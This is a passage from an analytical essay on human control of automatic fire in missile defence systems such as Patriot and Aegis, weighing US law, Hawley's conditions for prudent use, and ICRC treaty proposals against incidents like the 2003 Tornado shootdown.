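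US law hasn't settled whether missile defences may fire automatically. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 law under which missile defences may use lethal fire only by "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined the phrase. Automatic fire complies with the law if turning on automatic mode counts as such a decision, but breaks it if each shot needs its own.

Scharre's account of Aegis is the best defence of exercising control in advance. A captain who approves a doctrine statement, with time to think and officers to consult, may well exercise more judgement than a Patriot assistant who presses a switch for each target in a crowded queue. Automatic fire is then used only against targets that leave no alternative to it.

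A decision made in advance can go out of date. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's setting is unknown, but if its officers had activated a statement for unknown tracks because of that belief, Aegis would have kept applying it as the jets came back. A narrow statement limits the damage, as does one that expires after a few minutes unless renewed.

Bode and Watts also worry that automatic air defences affect what is accepted elsewhere. They argue that decades of use have created an unspoken norm that a small human role is good enough, and that this norm weakens treaty talks before they produce anything. For example, *Appropriate autonomy* (Armed Forces Journal, 2010) replied to two Army officers who wanted a firm line against machines making life-or-death decisions. It called such lines "overly simplistic", arguing that Patriot and Aegis had had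 fully autonomous modes for decades.

That inference is weak because an incoming missile gives the defender only seconds, while a weapon that searches for tanks controls when it attacks, so the first premise does not apply to it. But the example supports their claim about how people use the precedent. The precedent is also widespread. Scharre (2018) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire under human supervision, and Bode and Watts cite a count of 89 countries with air defence systems of the general type.

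Their evidence that control has failed has the same limit as Hawley's, because all four of their cases ended with aircraft destroyed.

### Hawley's conditions for prudent use

Hawley accepts automatic fire, provided that its users are prudent, which for him involves three requirements.

Users must accept that the system makes mistakes and build trust gradually from experience with particular situations. Operators must be experts, trained on "tough cases" that extend their understanding of the system. The military must also change how it develops such weapons. It now fixes detailed requirements at the start and saves most of the serious testing for the end, when little can still be redesigned. Hawley calls this an "irreversible waterfall", a description that fits the 2006 Patriot test.

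The Army has done more to address the first requirement than the second. A unit that met all three would resemble what the researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in these organisations stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time. Hawley does not think Patriot units qualify, and he notes that some such organisations had to build a separate culture that put them at odds with their parent service.

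He also calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an "unreasonable performance expectation", which is a reason to doubt that his own conditions are enough. If experts can't supervise reliably either, expertise cannot make the fourth premise true.

The conditions are more convincing as advice about when to turn automatic mode on. Officers usually have minutes or hours to make that decision, and experienced people can make it well. An officer who has seen false tracks and knows how many friendly aircraft are due back can keep the launchers out of automatic until a raid is likely. Hawley says his field is much better at predicting what kinds of error will occur than when they will occur. Misidentifying a friendly jet as it descended on its way home was a predictable kind of error, so a unit could have prepared for it without knowing which night it would happen.

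Some accidents would remain. Hawley borrows Charles Perrow's term "normal accidents" for failures that a system's complexity makes inevitable. He expects weapons like Patriot to stay for years in a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to run alone and too automated for people to supervise well. The comparison of late launches and wrong shots is meant to count these accidents against automatic fire.

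### What a treaty would change

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not ask states to give up automatic air defence. Crews use today's supervised close-in weapons mostly against missiles and where civilians are absent. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites this as evidence that militaries already impose workable limits, though not uniformly effective ones. The ICRC wants a treaty to set such limits before militaries loosen them in practice. Bode and Watts see much the same practice as a warning.

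Article 36, the campaign group that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, welcomed the Red Cross's proposal to ban some weapons and regulate the rest. Bode and Watts want the treaty to go further and write their three requirements into law, in line with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

The campaigners' best argument for acting early is the history of earlier weapons rules. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Because that too proved inadequate, most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. States banned blinding laser weapons before anyone used them widely, and so avoided the intermediate steps.

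Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, after which it can select and engage a target with no further human action. Before activating it, the person must have considered everything that could trigger a strike, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. On 2 April 2003, activation came with the order to bring the launchers to ready. On this reading, the tactical director was already making the decision to attack, though he thought he was only preparing for it.

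The ICRC also rejects speed as an excuse. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and another available weapon or method would have let a person prevent civilian harm, the law may require the commander to choose the slower one. A Patriot battery always has such an alternative in its semi-automatic mode. A commander would have to explain why that mode was not feasible, which is much harder on a quiet night near a busy air route than during a raid.

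These rules would have done less to protect the three airmen who died in 2003. The law that the ICRC interprets protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, and it counts fighter jets among objects that are military by nature. A treaty limiting automatic fire to such objects would therefore still allow automatic fire at a Tornado. The proposed requirements that people supervise a weapon, and that it deactivate itself when nobody can, are more relevant. They would apply directly to the crew near Najaf who reportedly left their system running while they took cover. For example, a battery could leave automatic mode whenever nobody touched its console for a minute.

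The condition that civilians be absent would have protected Flight 752 if the crew's system was in automatic mode, because Iran would have had to clear the corridor or keep the mode off. The condition is much harder to accept for a city under attack. A government can clear the airspace but not the ground, where the people the battery is defending live. Taken literally, the condition forbids automatic fire where a missile that got through would kill the most people. Governments that own Patriots are unlikely to agree to that without an exemption like the one for local defence in Directive 3000.09.
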